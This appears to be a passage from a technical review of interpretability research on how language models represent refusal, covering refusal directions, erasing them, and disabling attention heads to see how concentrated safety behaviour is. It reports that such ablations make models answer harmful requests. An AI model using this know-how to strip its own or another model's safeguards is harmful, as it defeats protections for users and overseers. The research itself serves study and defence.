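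Even directions at right angles can depend on each other. If an MLP in layer 8 detects the first direction and writes the second, erasing the first before that layer will also remove the second. Wollschläger and colleagues found that when they erased one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the hidden states in later layers also pointed less along the other.

They therefore looked for directions that met a stricter condition, that erasing either one leaves the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each new one tended to affect refusal less than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together had a larger effect, which supports the idea that they act on partly separate mechanisms. But the search trained all of them to produce the same kinds of replies, which came from the original difference-of-means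 direction. The search also only shows which directions can change refusal, and a model may not rely on all of them for ordinary prompts.

### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech and crime, and replies to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The main difference was in the wording, as some directions led to moral objections and others to confused or apologetic replies.

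The similarity is partly due to the strength of the intervention. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the eleven directions raised refusals to at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, so their effects could differ little. Erasing the directions revealed more of the differences between them. The table shows what share of the refusals of harmful prompts stopped after erasure.

| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all eleven kinds |
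|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

These results suggest that the directions share a common part. Suppose each direction is r_i = c + t_i, where *c* is common to all of them and the *t*s are specific parts of the same length as *c*, at right angles to it and to each other. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of

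|c|²/(|c|² + |t|²) = 0.5

which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding any of the directions adds *c*, so they all increase refusals. Erasing a single one removes only half of a signal along *c*. The specific parts mostly cancel out in the average of all eleven, and erasing that average removes 11/12, or about 92%.

The real directions are less regular than this. The paper also reports that erasing one safety-related direction made refusals on safety grounds collapse, so the percentages in the table probably depend a lot on the mix of test prompts.

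Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of features from a large learned set, and found further evidence that different kinds of refusal share a common part. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few. Several of the shared features seemed to stand for harm in one set of prompts and for the model's limitations in another. A language model helped label the features, so some of these differences in meaning may come from the examples it was given.

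On this evidence, a few directions strongly influence refusal. The claim that there is exactly one refusal direction fits some experiments well, but it doesn't explain the differences between kinds of refusal or the remaining refusals in Llama 2.

### Why one direction is not one layer

Even if a model had only one refusal direction, that wouldn't show that refusal happens in a particular layer. Arditi and colleagues calculated each direction from the hidden states at one layer, but erased it at every layer and every token position. Their result shows that refusal depends on this direction, but not which layer produces it.

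Although the direction was added at only one layer, the residual stream carries it to all later layers, and those layers produce the refusal. The experiment can therefore show from which layer onwards the model responds to the direction, but the signal may normally come from several earlier layers.

The query, key and value layers also affect the direction indirectly, because attention writes to the residual stream only through the output projection.

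The best layer for an intervention also differs between models. When D'Incà and colleagues amplified the refusal direction at one layer at a time, refusals of harmful images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL 3.5. Krea 2 uses a Qwen3-VL model as its text encoder, but this doesn't make layer 16 its safety layer, because the researchers measured written refusals and took the refusal direction from the last token before the reply.

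### Concentration depends on training

How many heads a model's safety depends on can change with further training, even when the architecture stays the same. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* with Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2 chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They scored each head by how much of its output at the last token lay along the refusal direction:

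score = |O·r|/‖r‖

where O is the head's output after the output projection and *r* is the refusal direction. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful prompts. Disabling even a moderate number substantially increased harmful answers. For example, Llama 3 answered a harmful request that it normally refused once they had disabled 50 of its 1,024 heads.

Disabling more heads also damaged the replies. Qwen increasingly responded that it wasn't sure what the user meant.

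| Heads disabled in Qwen | Non-committal or confused replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 150 | 36% |
| 200 | 46% |

A classifier may count such a reply as safe, even though the model hasn't recognised any harm. With 200 heads disabled, about a fifth of the total, the share of harmful answers no longer measures safety alone.

Huang and colleagues found the most important heads mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found them mainly in the early ones. The two methods measure different things. Huang and colleagues give a head a high score if it writes to the refusal direction itself, while Zhou and colleagues measured whether disabling a head prevents a refusal. Disabling an early head can do so even if that head writes nothing along the refusal direction, because it may supply information to the later heads that do.

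To spread safety over more heads, Huang and colleagues trained the models further on 256 harmful instructions together with harmless ones. During training on the harmful instructions, they switched off each head with a 50% chance, so the model couldn't rely on any particular head. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers disabled heads. The table shows the share of harmful answers under four attacks meant to bypass refusals, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model refused.

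| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38% to 100% | 0% to 0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 | 74% to 100% | 0% to 1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81% to 100% | 0% to 2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2 | 75% to 100% | 0.7% to 21% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

The improvement is large, over-refusal hardly changed, and MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points. But the original models used for comparison hadn't received the extra safety training, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from switching off heads. The head-disabling test is more direct evidence that the method spread safety across heads.

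McGrath and colleagues found that a model can compensate for disabled parts even if it was trained without dropout, a common method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier explanations had held that models learn this redundancy from dropout. A researcher therefore can't infer how concentrated a safety behaviour is in a text encoder from its architecture or from the absence of dropout.

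### Where to look and where to edit

The best place to change a behaviour may differ from the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing, the noise-based method that Basu and colleagues applied to CLIP, to find the layers that seemed to store a fact, and then edited MLPs in various layers to replace it. The tracing results did not usefully predict which layer would be best to edit. In one variant of the task, they had some relationship to editing success, but the layer's position in the network predicted success far better.

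One simple explanation is that each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Suppose that, for some question, layer 5 adds 3 to the score of "Paris" as the answer. An edit to layer 9 that adds 4 to the score of "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 5 still adds 3 to "Paris". Editing layer 5 might not change the answer if layer 7 also adds to the score of "Paris".

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about which layer was responsible for a behaviour before the edit. A developer might make an image generator safer by editing the encoder's last value layer, even if layers much earlier in the encoder already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. An edit can also succeed in the layer that was originally responsible, as it did in CLIP's first attention layer in Basu and colleagues' experiments.

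### When one head or layer is enough

Some functions do belong largely to one component. Elhage and colleagues described heads that record the preceding token. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 that mainly lowers a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This head also helps to explain compensation. If a researcher disables the earlier heads that predict the word, this head has less to suppress, so part of the lost score returns.

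Both functions are simple enough for one head, which can find a position and copy or suppress what is there. A function is also more likely to depend on one component if the relevant information has to pass through that component. In a causal encoder, for example, a single early head might be the only one that moves information about a verb to the position of its object. Every later component that uses the verb and object together would then depend on that head.

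The choice of prompts matters too. If all the harmful prompts in a test have the form "kill the neighbour", a head that links verbs with objects can look like the source of the encoder's safety behaviour. That head would do little for prompts about nudity or hate symbols, where a single word may be enough to identify the harm. A narrow safety behaviour, such as suppressing one particular concept, could plausibly depend on one head or layer. A behaviour that covers many kinds of harm is less likely to, although Zhou and colleagues' result for Llama 2 shows that a single head can sometimes still have a large effect.
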